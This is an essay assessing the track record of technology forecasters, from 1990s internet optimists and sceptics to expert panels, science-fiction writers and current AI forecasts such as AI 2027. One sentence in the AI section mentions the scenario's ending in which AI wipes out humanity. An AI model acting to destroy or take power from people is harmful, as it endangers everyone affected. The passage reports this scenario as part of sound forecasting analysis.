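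Webb is therefore wrong if he means that nobody warned about online hatred or manipulation. But few of these writers tried to say how large the harms would be, which is harder than seeing that they are possible. Some also disagreed about which way an effect would go. Negroponte and the novelist Michael Crichton looked forward to software that would assemble a personal newspaper for each reader. Robert Kraut, a psychologist who was studying how 50 families used the internet, worried in 1995 that the internet made it "more efficient to be parochial". He also saw people coming across new interests online, and said he didn't know which effect would be stronger.

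### Dangers that changed nothing

Negroponte named harms but gave them no weight in his forecast. In the last chapter of *Being Digital*, he predicted that digital technology would bring invasions of privacy, data theft, and the loss of many jobs to automation. He then returned to his optimism, writing that the digital age would decentralise, globalise, harmonise and empower. He did not explain why these effects would outweigh the dangers or suggest what anyone should do about the lost jobs.

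"The Long Boom" has the same weakness. It lists ten dangers but leaves them out of its story. If each had only a 10 percent chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of avoiding all ten would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so a forecaster who took the list seriously would have expected at least one to occur.

The list doesn't include attacks on computer networks, although Schwartz had heard about them. When he interviewed the Pentagon strategist Andrew Marshall for *Wired* in 1995, Marshall told him that a database has so many unpredictable routes into it that it "seems intrinsically impossible to protect".

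Even Schrage, who described the commercial pressure accurately, softened his conclusion. He expected the internet's culture to resist that pressure, and in another part of his article, quoted by Elon University, he predicted that digital media would influence advertising more than the reverse.

Howard Rheingold, who wrote about online communities, took their dangers seriously. In *Newsweek* in 1993, he said that people could build "a grassroots electronic democracy" if they kept their freedom of speech and if high prices did not restrict access to the wealthy. He also expected swindlers to exploit the distance between people's real and online identities. Because his forecast about democracy was conditional, readers could check whether its conditions were being met.

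### What disappointed the experts by 2004

In September 2004, the Pew Internet & American Life Project and Elon University asked technology specialists, scholars and industry leaders about the internet's past and future. About 1,200 people responded, according to a *New York Times* article that umedamochio (2005) quotes in *Internet Predictions Database*. One of the survey's 24 questions asked where the internet had fallen short of what people had expected ten years earlier.

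Pew Research Center's *The Future of the Internet I* reports that many respondents complained about spam and viruses, and quite a few about the digital divide, the gap between people with and without good access. Many also thought education, health care and civic life had been slow to adopt the internet. One respondent wrote "Enhanced democracy: NOT", and another wrote that "we forgot to build the Internet with enough security and economics". Peter Levine, who studied civic participation, said spam and viruses were worse than he would have predicted, and that he was equally surprised by blogs and by having one himself.

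Some surprises were pleasant. Charles Firestone of the Aspen Institute had expected online commerce to do more damage to local shops and taxes than it had by then. Others said search, mobile communication and file sharing had arrived faster than they expected.

These answers are useful because they come from people who had followed the internet closely, many of them early users. But Pew published only examples and didn't report how many people gave each answer, so we can't tell how common any one disappointment was. It was also very early to judge side effects. Facebook was a few months old and open only to students, and YouTube, Twitter and the iPhone did not exist.

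Side effects can be hard to recognise in advance. One respondent, for example, wanted a kitchen appliance that would track the children's phones and report that Mary was at a friend's house and Tommy was in the park. Parents can now easily track their children's phones, and companies that sell location data can easily track them too.

### Promises of democracy and harmony

Several optimists predicted the opposite of what followed for democracy and peace. In a 1995 *Wired* column recorded by Elon University, Negroponte wrote that being digital could "decentralize control, and help harmonize people", and that the nation-state might go away. The writer George Gilder went further in a 1994 book excerpt, also recorded by Elon, predicting that microelectronics would "undermine all totalitarian regimes" because computers increased the powers of the people far faster than the powers of surveillance.

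The media scholar James Curran checked promises like these in openDemocracy's *Why has the Internet changed so little?*, using data up to 2011. He thought forecasters had inferred social change from what the internet could do, such as carry messages cheaply across borders, without considering the society that would use it.

Curran listed seven obstacles to global understanding, including poverty, language, censorship, nationalist news and real conflicts of interest. Only about 30 percent of the world's people were online in 2011, and about 15 percent understood English, the nearest thing to a common language. Racist groups also used the internet to reach children and find allies abroad. Stormfront, an American white supremacist site, had more than 52,000 active users in 2005.

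This is good evidence that the internet does not automatically make people tolerant, but Curran did not measure its overall effect on tolerance. Two of his obstacles have since become much smaller. The share of people online has more than doubled since 2011, and software now translates between major languages almost instantly. Negroponte and others had expected the internet to make conflict less likely, yet the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since its records began in 1946, though nobody blames the internet for most of them.

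Gilder's prediction about police states has done no better. In its 2025 report, Freedom House found that internet freedom had declined worldwide for the fifteenth year in a row. Conditions worsened in 28 of the 72 countries it assessed and improved in 17. China and Myanmar had the lowest scores. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, estimated that 72 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024, the highest share since 1978. That figure includes India, whose classification as an autocracy is controversial.

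Gilder correctly predicted that chips would give ordinary people powers once limited to governments and large companies, but he wrongly assumed that governments would gain less from them. The fall in prices that put cameras in people's phones also let police install cameras across cities. A government can also order a phone company to hand over all its customers' records at once, while protesters have to find and trust one another before they can use the same technology together.

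The Arab uprisings of 2011 briefly seemed to prove Gilder right. Protesters used phones and social media, and four rulers fell. Curran pointed out that only one of the six countries with major uprisings, Bahrain, was among the top five Arab countries for internet and Facebook use. He attributed the revolts mainly to unemployment, food prices and repression. His comparison shows that internet access was not enough to cause a revolt, but not whether Egyptians could have organised theirs as quickly without it. Of the six countries, only Tunisia stayed democratic for several years, and its president dismantled much of its democracy after 2021.

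### Did the internet cause the damage?

A failed promise about a technology doesn't prove that the technology did harm. Democracies can decline for many reasons, and researchers disagree about how much digital media contributed to their decline.

Sergei Guriev and two colleagues studied the arrival of fast mobile internet in 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. As coverage spread, people's confidence in their governments fell, but only where the government did not censor the internet, and it fell more where the government controlled the traditional press. Part of the lost confidence was therefore probably justified, because people were learning about corruption that newspapers could not report. In Europe, however, populist opposition parties gained votes as coverage spread.

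A 2023 review of 496 studies from around the world, led by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, found that digital media use tended to accompany more political participation and knowledge, but also lower trust and more populism and polarisation. The benefits were clearest in autocracies and new democracies, and the harms were clearest in established democracies. Most of the studies measured only correlations, so the link to these harms may arise because angry people spend more time online.

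Experiments avoid that problem, but their results conflict. Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 elections. The volunteers' political views became somewhat less polarised, and they felt slightly happier, but they knew less about the news. In 2020 a team that included Allcott ran a similar experiment with about 35,000 users of Facebook and Instagram, and found little or no effect on polarisation. Another study found that polarisation in the United States had grown fastest among the oldest people, who used the internet least.

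These findings don't show that the internet is harmless, because a short experiment on individuals can't measure its indirect effects. A person who leaves Facebook for a few weeks still lives among people who use it, votes for politicians who campaign on it and watches television news that reports what happens there. The forecast that digital media would strengthen democracy everywhere was wrong, but the evidence doesn't establish that digital media are the main cause of democracy's troubles.

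### Power without a centre

Gilder also predicted in 1994 that within ten years personal computers would "unseat the emperors of the mass media". He expected broadcasters to give way to networks of equal machines with "no center at all", according to Elon University. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape, similarly said the internet was too dynamic for any single company to control everything.

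The first half of Gilder's forecast came true late but in recognisable form. May 2025 was the first full month in which Americans spent more television time on streaming services than on broadcast and cable channels combined, which gives a stretch factor of about 3.1. The second half is a consequence error, because a few very large companies replaced the ones that used to dominate television. YouTube alone had about an eighth of all television viewing that month.

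Curran's audit found that established news organisations were still dominant in 2011. Television was the main source of national news in all six rich countries in one survey. About 80 percent of American traffic to news sites went to the top 7 percent of them, and established news organisations owned two-thirds of those top sites. Newspapers and broadcasters had used their reputations and existing reporters to dominate online news as well.

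That finding has not lasted. In 2025 the Reuters Institute found that more Americans got news from social media and video sites, 54 percent, than from television, 50 percent. Individual presenters now reach audiences that once required a broadcasting licence, much as optimists promised, but they depend on a few platforms, which decide what to recommend. Curran's other finding about news has held up better. He reported that the number of American journalists fell by 26 percent between 2000 and 2009. Newspapers then cut more than half of their remaining newsroom jobs over the following decade or so.

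Many people in the late 1990s also believed, according to Curran, that the internet would let small companies compete with large ones on equal terms. Instead, the four largest American computer and software stores raised their combined market share from 35 percent in 1997 to 73 percent in 2007. The growth of chain stores probably explains much of that increase, so online markets provide stronger evidence against that belief. An American court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, where it handled almost 90 percent of queries. The research company WARC estimated that Google, Meta and Amazon took more than half of all advertising revenue outside China in 2025.

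Optimists overlooked how cheap distribution favours the company that is already largest. It lets thousands of small companies start, but it also lets one company serve the whole world. A local newspaper once had little competition because its rivals could not deliver to the same doorsteps. Online, everybody can reach the best-known service, and each new user brings it more data and advertisers and gives other people one more friend to find there.

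A few companies can dominate a market without controlling it permanently. Another American judge ruled in November 2025 that Meta did not have an illegal monopoly, largely because TikTok and YouTube competed with it for people's time. Andreessen's claim that no single company would control everything is still literally true. But Gilder had predicted no centre at all, and a market with three or four centres is much closer to the television industry he wanted to abolish than to the one he predicted.

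### Electricity

Forecasters both greatly underestimated and greatly overestimated how much electricity computers would use. In 1990 Kurzweil wrote that computer chips used insignificant amounts of power. This was fair for a single chip. Intel's 486 processor, released the year before, used about five watts, less than a tenth of what an ordinary light bulb needed.

But a country's power stations have to supply all of its chips. The total depends on three things:

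electricity used = number of calculations × energy per calculation + cooling and other overheads

For decades, engineers halved the energy per calculation about every year and a half. Customers responded by doing far more calculations, and some chips also came to draw much more power. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022, can use 700 watts, and a large data centre contains tens of thousands of them. Kurzweil confidently extended the trend in computing power but did not multiply it by the energy each calculation would need.

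Peter Huber and Mark Mills made the opposite mistake in a 1999 *Forbes* article, "Dig more coal – the PCs are coming". They estimated that the internet already used 8 percent of American electricity and thought it reasonable to expect computers and networks to use half within ten years. Both were optimistic about technology. They treated rising demand for power as a sign of progress, and Huber appears in the Elon study predicting that markets would improve "beyond recognition".

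Their starting figures were far too high. They assumed that a typical personal computer and its accessories needed about 1,000 watts, but researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, led by Jonathan Koomey, put the figure below 200. The laboratory estimated that all office, telephone and network equipment together used about 3 percent of American electricity in 2000. In 2010, a year after the forecast's deadline, data centres used about 2 percent. Home computers and phones would have added to that, but not nearly enough to reach the half that they had forecast.

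Demand then stayed fairly flat for several years because companies moved their work from small, wasteful server rooms to large, efficient data centres. As AI grew, those savings no longer kept demand flat. In a 2024 report for the US Department of Energy, the same laboratory estimated that American data centres used 58 terawatt-hours in 2014 and 176 in 2023, when they accounted for 4.4 percent of the country's electricity use. It expected the share to reach 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028. The International Energy Agency estimated the worldwide share at about 1.5 percent in 2024, but data centres are concentrated in certain places, and in Ireland they used more than a fifth of metered electricity that year.

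American data centres' electricity use grew by about 13 percent a year between 2014 and 2023. If that growth continued and all other demand stayed the same, data centres would use half of American electricity around 2048, which would give Huber and Mills a stretch factor of nearly 5. This calculation extends a recent trend, as theirs did, so it deserves little more trust. Anyone who had built power stations based on their forecast would have struggled to sell the electricity, because total American demand hardly grew between 2007 and 2020. A power company that had relied on Kurzweil's claim would have done well for thirty years and then run short.

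## Whether other forecasters did better

Kurzweil, Huber and Mills all misjudged how much electricity computers would use, but we can only tell whether techno-optimists were worse forecasters than others by comparing them with people who made predictions at the same time, or with a simple rule that anyone could have followed. Kurzweil's 42 percent hit rate for 2009 means little until we know how others would have done on the same questions.

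Few studies compare techno-optimists' forecasts about computing with other people's. Luke Muehlhauser looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He found that forecasters had seldom said how confident they were, and that researchers usually had no record of what an ordinary informed person expected at the time. Most arguments about whether long-range forecasting works therefore rely on anecdotes, with each side listing the successes or failures that support its view.

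Judging forecasters by memorable examples favours those who make many predictions. Luu points out that a forecaster who makes 500 predictions and gets 4 percent of them right still has 20 successes to advertise. This method also puts sceptics at a disadvantage, because a wrong "this won't catch on" is funnier, and so more memorable, than a correct one. Few people remember who correctly doubted in 1995 that virtual reality headsets would sell.

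### The sceptics of 1995

Clifford Stoll's *Newsweek* article of February 1995 appears in many collections of bad predictions. Stoll wrote that there was no trustworthy way to send money over the internet, and that even if there were, online shops would lack salespeople, which he considered essential. Amazon opened to the public less than five months later. He also wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. In 2010 Stoll called the article a howler.

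Some of Stoll's other claims were more accurate. He mocked the idea that the internet would make shops obsolete, and in 2024 about five-sixths of American retail sales were still offline. He described the internet as a mass of unedited data where people harassed one another and made anonymous threats. He said that no CD-ROM could replace a competent teacher. After schools closed in 2020, American nine-year-olds' average maths score fell by seven points in two years, and pupils generally lost more where schools stayed remote for longer. The pandemic disrupted children's lives in other ways too, so remote teaching explains only part of the fall.

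His claim that computers isolate people has less support. Robert Kraut, a psychologist who was studying families' internet use in 1995, reported in 1998 that people who went online more became slightly lonelier. When his team followed up with many of the same people, the effect had mostly disappeared.

Robert Metcalfe knew far more about networks than Stoll did. He had helped to invent Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office. In December 1995 he predicted in the trade magazine *InfoWorld* that the internet would "catastrophically collapse" in 1996, partly because of overloaded lines and poor security. There were some serious failures that year, including one in August that cut off about six million America Online customers for 19 hours. That amounted to about 114 million lost hours of use, but Metcalfe's measure of a catastrophe was a billion. His forecast was wrong,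 though at least everybody could check it within a year. In 1997 he put his column in a blender and ate it in front of an audience.

The economist Paul Krugman made an equally famous mistake in 1998, when he wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine. He greatly underestimated what people would do online. But his forecast was arguably closer than "The Long Boom" on growth, since American productivity growth fell back to roughly its old rate after 2004.

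Nobody has audited the sceptics of the 1990s as a group, so they have no hit rate to compare with Kurzweil's. Luu looked quickly and informally at well-known pessimists and thought they had done no better than the optimists. One of them, Paul Ehrlich, wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. He later changed this to "the 1970s and 1980s", much as optimists move their deadlines.

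Sceptics do much better when they can choose which claims to attack. Bryan Caplan won all 23 of the bets he reported, though he had some luck. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left on 31 January 2020. Someone using his method in 1995 would have avoided Kurzweil's errors but would not have foreseen the smartphone.

### Panels, reports and armies

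Organised forecasters provide a better comparison because they left long lists of predictions. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts grade the list. The grades were "Bingo", "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?" (short for "What were they thinking?"). An innovation passed if its average grade was "Okay" or better.

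About 45 percent of the hundred forecasts from 1967 were judged correct. Satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business were among the best predictions, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst. The forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 percent correct, and no other field did better than 50 percent. Albright attributes this to the trend in computing, which was already visible in 1967. Falling costs let more people experiment with computers, which helped to lower costs again. The gap is large, but each of the nine fields had only about eleven forecasts on average, so a few different grades would have noticeably changed the figure for computing.

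Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list of 100 innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks they meant that this many would come true. His evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they would have bet on at even money, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, five to one in favour, is a probability of 83 percent, so they must have thought the first hundred were likelier than that.

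In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) checked about 300 forecasts collected from many documents. They found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. About 38 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer ones. Carie Mullins, a co-author, extended the work in 2012 for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the department wanted a baseline for judging new forecasting methods. In both studies, forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate.

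Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of long-term forecasts only, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018). Mullins took 761 usable forecasts from 16 reports by bodies such as NASA and the United Nations, and could establish the outcomes of 435. A forecast counted as a success if the event came within 30 percent of the time allowed, early or late, so something predicted in 1970 for 2000 could happen anywhere from 1991 to 2009. Even so, only 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35 percent. For technology forecasts alone, the figure was 37 percent.

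Forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for forecasts from expert panels. This is weak evidence against experts, because almost all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND Corporation study. Mullins found no clear difference between forecasts for ten years ahead and those for more than twenty, though the earlier research had found one. She concluded that every method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser, who had commissioned her study, did not find her model of guessing convincing.

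Mullins also found that long-term forecasts were as likely to set dates too late as too early. If so, not all forecasters share Kurzweil's tendency to set dates too early. But her measure of timing errors, like any other, leaves out predictions that still haven't come true.

The highest score comes from military forecasts. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assesses 81 statements about 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), giving 637 grades. The average accuracy was 0.76. Statements about information, such as sensors and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

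The military writers' score was about three times Kurzweil's 24 percent for 2019, but they were judged by a more lenient rule. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as a success if even one system anywhere in the world had passed its final tests, gone on sale or entered use, including experimental use. Kurzweil would probably have scored much higher under that rule, because many of his statements failed on words such as "routinely", which required widespread use. Kott and Perconti had good reason to ignore adoption, since armies may not buy a weapon until they need it, but techno-optimists made many of their mistakes in predicting adoption. Kott and Perconti also did not count important technologies that the forecasters had failed to predict.

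Albright, Kott and Perconti, and Fye and colleagues all found that forecasts about computing or information did better than forecasts about other subjects. The techno-optimists were therefore working in an unusually predictable field, so a hit rate of 42 percent is less impressive than it would be in medicine, for example.

### Three science-fiction writers

In 2014 newspapers praised Isaac Asimov's predictions for that year, which he had made in an article fifty years earlier, but as usual they picked out the best ones. Holden Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports a fuller check, which he commissioned from the consultancy Arb Research in 2022. Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, chose Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their fiction rather than for being right about the future.

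Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the three men's non-fiction, and extracted every prediction it could find. Contractors graded each as right, wrong, or "ambiguous or near miss". Most predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. It also offered readers $5 for each entry they got corrected. The table covers predictions for at least thirty years ahead, and its last column shows the effect of counting every ambiguous case and near miss as wrong.

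| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, leaving these out | Hit rate, counting these as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov correctly predicted in 1964 that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw people doing business from Tahiti as easily as from London, but thought robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein predicted that medicine would conquer cancer, the common cold and tooth decay.

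Arb also rated how difficult each prediction was. Heinlein got only one of his 17 difficult predictions right, not counting near misses, but Asimov got 10 of 21 and Clarke 14 of 24, slightly better than their overall rates. It's strange for difficult predictions to come true more often than easy ones. Hindsight may explain it, since the graders knew the outcomes and the label for the top difficulty rating included "prescient", a word hardly anyone would use for a failed prediction.

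Arb's project took about eight person-weeks. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, written for Sage, a group that makes forecasting tools, Jonny Spicer tested whether language models could do some of this work. He gave OpenAI's o1 model one Asimov article in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The model found ten of them and gave seven of those the same score as Arb had.

With a sample of only ten, seven agreements are compatible with a true rate of agreement anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. Spicer had also adjusted his instructions to bring the model's scores closer to Arb's. But models have improved greatly since he described the trial in January 2025. If they can grade reliably, somebody could apply one set of rules to hundreds of optimists and sceptics, which would finally provide a proper comparison group.

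### Is the record "fine"?

Karnofsky thought Asimov looked impressive, Heinlein unserious and Clarke somewhere in between, and called their overall record "fine". He was arguing against people who think nobody can say anything useful about the world decades ahead, a view that would undermine his own writing about AI. He acknowledged having no numerical benchmark for "fine". In the same article he placed Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine".

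Luu thinks Karnofsky judges the forecasts too generously at every stage. He objects to leaving out the near misses in Arb's data, because those predictions were still wrong. He also found entries that contain no prediction. Arb marked one passage "unambiguously right" although it is only a series of questions, such as whether computers would make professional sport too predictable to be interesting. In another, the forecaster wrote only that something "may well" happen.

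On Kurzweil's forecasts, Luu objects to counting "weakly true" as true, and to adding up all the volunteers' grades when some volunteers had skipped statements. He prefers to average the grades for each statement in the 2019 audit and round to the nearest point on the scale. This method rates three of the 105 statements "true" and 32 "false".

Luu is right that a list of questions is not a prediction and doesn't belong in the data, but he didn't count such entries, so we don't know how much they affect the hit rates. He is less convincing about the skipped statements. Twenty-four volunteers graded all 105 statements and supplied 2,520 of the 3,078 grades, or 82 percent, so the skipping can't have distorted the total very much. His count of three "true" statements also understates Kurzweil's successes, because an average only rounds to "true" if nearly everybody agrees. If 70 percent of graders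 choose "true" and 30 percent choose "weakly false", the average is 1.9, which rounds to "weakly true". But an average of "false" requires just as much agreement, and Kurzweil still has more than ten times as many clear failures as clear successes.

The rest of the dispute is about whether a near miss deserves credit and how good a record has to be before we call it "fine". These are questions of standards, which no fact can settle. Even Luu accepts that the three writers did far better than the futurists he graded, though he thinks the scores aren't comparable because the writers' predictions were vaguer.

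Karnofsky has the better case against ignoring long-range forecasts altogether. Even under the strictest count in the table, the writers were right more than a third of the time, and some of their correct predictions were quite specific. But Luu is more persuasive about the risk of relying on one forecaster's detailed picture of the future, since even Clarke, who had the best record of the three, was wrong more often than right.

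### What better forecasters had in common

Luu's main finding is that the poor forecasters applied one or two big ideas to everything. Kurzweil relied on exponential growth, and Michio Kaku often relied on quantum physics. The better forecasters understood their subject in detail. Luu's examples are Steve Yegge, a programmer at Amazon and then Google, and the leaders of Microsoft in the early to mid-1990s. In internal memos, Bill Gates and his colleagues foresaw that the web browser could become a platform for other software and threaten Windows.

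The business futurist Patrick Dixon's forecasts show how detailed knowledge helps. In 1998 he saw that phone lines were getting cheaper and predicted that homes would have many of them by 2005. He was roughly right about the price. But he expected mobile phones and digital technology to spread quickly, which would give people little reason to install more lines. He also predicted that calls would become so cheap that companies would stop recording them individually. Comparing the amount of data in a call with the few numbers needed to bill for it would have shown that keeping records would remain cheap.

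Good forecasters also examined their own mistakes closely. Luu gave Yegge 4.5 out of 9 for his 2004 predictions, and Yegge thought readers had been too generous to him. Kurzweil, by contrast, scored his own predictions twice as high as Armstrong's volunteers did. Learning from other people's mistakes is less reliable. The physicist Gerard O'Neill noticed that earlier futurists had underestimated progress in spaceflight, so he predicted many space colonies by about 2010.

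Luu picked his successful forecasters from memory after everyone he graded from Wikipedia's list had done badly, which he acknowledges may have biased his choice. Some well-informed people also forecast badly. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer had access to information as good as Gates had, but in 2007 he said the iPhone had no chance of winning a significant share of the market. Metcalfe, another counterexample, knew as much about networks as almost anyone alive. Deep knowledge probably helps, but we can't tell from these examples how much.

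Philip Tetlock's research is stronger evidence because he collected the forecasts before anybody knew the results. For a book published in 2005, he asked 284 experts to estimate the probabilities of political and economic events. He called those who interpreted everything through one big theory hedgehogs, and those who combined many ideas foxes. The foxes were more accurate, which fits Luu's finding about big ideas.

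Tetlock's study fits Luu's finding about deep knowledge less well, because its specialists did hardly better on their own subject than well-informed outsiders. Luu thinks the two kinds of forecast differ, since his experts were mostly judging whether a technological trend would continue, while Tetlock's often had to predict events that could depend on a coincidence. Later work supports the idea that the subject matters. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) covers forecasts up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders. A country needs years of visible preparation to build a bomb, so there is more for a specialist to know.

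In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser wrote that futurists are much better at predicting what will be technically feasible than their educated contemporaries, who nearly always underestimate it. But he thought futurists often predicted dates that were too early, and were no better than anyone else at predicting social effects or which inventions would sell. These were his impressions from reading the history of technology, and he said that a systematic survey would be useful.

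Fye and colleagues found that expert panels were best at predicting whether something would happen, and numerical methods were best at predicting when. In Mullins's sample, forecasts about the economy, which is closer to social effects than to engineering, succeeded about half as often as forecasts about technology (17 of 91). The methods may explain part of that gap, since more than half of the economic forecasts used scenarios and only a tenth extended measured trends.

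## What the record implies for current AI forecasts

Most techno-optimists of the 1980s and 1990s set their dates too early, which seems a good reason to push back the dates that people give for AI today. But doing this to ordinary expert forecasts in early 2025 would have made them less accurate, because AI's abilities improved faster than most experts expected. However, anyone who expected little change in employment and economic growth by late 2026 would have been right.

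The case for discounting current AI forecasts depends on three assumptions, each only partly true: that today's forecasters resemble the earlier ones, that they use similar methods, and that they make the same kind of claim.

### How today's forecasts differ from Kurzweil's

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI companies might automate programming, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In one of their two endings, AI wipes out humanity. They shared Kurzweil's belief in rapid progress but did not promise that it would make people better off, so a correction for optimism about benefits doesn't apply to their forecast.

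*AI 2027* explains in a note added later that 2027 was the single most likely year for human-level AI, and that its forecasters' medians, the years by which they thought success as likely as not, were somewhat later. The medians are later because human-level AI could take decades longer than expected but can't arrive decades early. Treating 2027 as the median will make the forecast look more optimistic than it was.

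Forecasting methods have also changed. Kurzweil and Moravec had measurements of hardware but had to guess what machines would do with it. Forecasters can now measure abilities and extend those trends directly, as they once could with chess ratings. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long a skilled person would need. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that this "time horizon" at 50 percent reliability has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every three to four months since 2024. Many current forecasts also look only one to three years ahead, so an error in the trend has less time to grow.

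Predictions of superintelligence still rely on a feedback effect that nobody can measure in advance. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected AI to speed up its own improvement by doing AI research, much as Kurzweil expected better computers to speed up computer design. Kurzweil's formula for this feedback was badly wrong within twenty years, which is a good reason for caution about the current predictions.

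The record also gives good reason to doubt the grander promises about society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) note in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that many AI chief executives predict a century's worth of progress within a few years. Such predictions are much closer to "The Long Boom" than to a forecast of next year's score on a programming test.

### How *AI 2027* has scored

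Lifland and Kokotajlo, who wrote the AI 2027 scenario with three others, checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They assigned each numerical prediction a "pace of progress". If the scenario allowed eight months for an increase that took sixteen, for example, the pace would be 50 percent. They averaged the results by category and concluded that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, with a range of 58 to 66 percent depending on the method.

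The average hides large differences between predictions. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a full year) reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. That was six months after the scenario's publication in April instead of two, which gives a stretch factor of about 3. Over periods this short, a delay of a few months changes the factor a lot.

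The length of coding tasks AI could complete grew at 66 percent of the pace in the originally published graph, which contained an error, and at 104 percent of the pace in a central version of the forecasting model.

Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given a pace of 75 percent, and taking their median would have given 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figure they got by averaging the categories, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, which they considered less informative than measures of what AI can do. Although they were grading their own predictions, they did not choose the most flattering figure.

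In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. Part of the rise from its earlier estimate may come from a change in method, because the group had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including one on programming, where progress had been slow. The scenario's largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in the public's mind. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which the group thinks did not happen.

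A pace converts easily into a stretch factor:

stretch factor = 1 / pace

Progress at 65 percent of the predicted pace takes about 1.5 times as long as predicted. At 70 and 90 percent, it takes about 1.4 and 1.1 times as long. If somebody with the same record predicts in December 2026 that AI will gain some ability within two years, a 65 percent pace would mean it takes 3.1 years and arrives around the start of 2030. At 70 to 90 percent, it would arrive between early and late 2029. In the original scenario, AI advances from automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. At 65 percent of that pace, it would do so between late 2027 and mid-2029.

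This treats the pace as constant, which it may not be. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. By that estimate, AI's contribution 19 months after the scenario was published had reached the level forecast for 24 months, a stretch factor of about 0.8.

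Even the most aggressive version of their own model, less than three months old, had given that much acceleration a chance of under 4 percent. METR's estimate is rough, though, and METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times.

### Most forecasters expected slower progress

Kokotajlo and colleagues were unusual in predicting faster progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from a 2022 tournament. Participants underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier tournaments, underestimated it most. Williams reports that they gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July of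 that year.

A survey of forecasts for 2025 produced better results. Epoch AI and two partners analysed the answers of 421 people, most of whom were fairly new to AI work. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that this would turn out extremely badly.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
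|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

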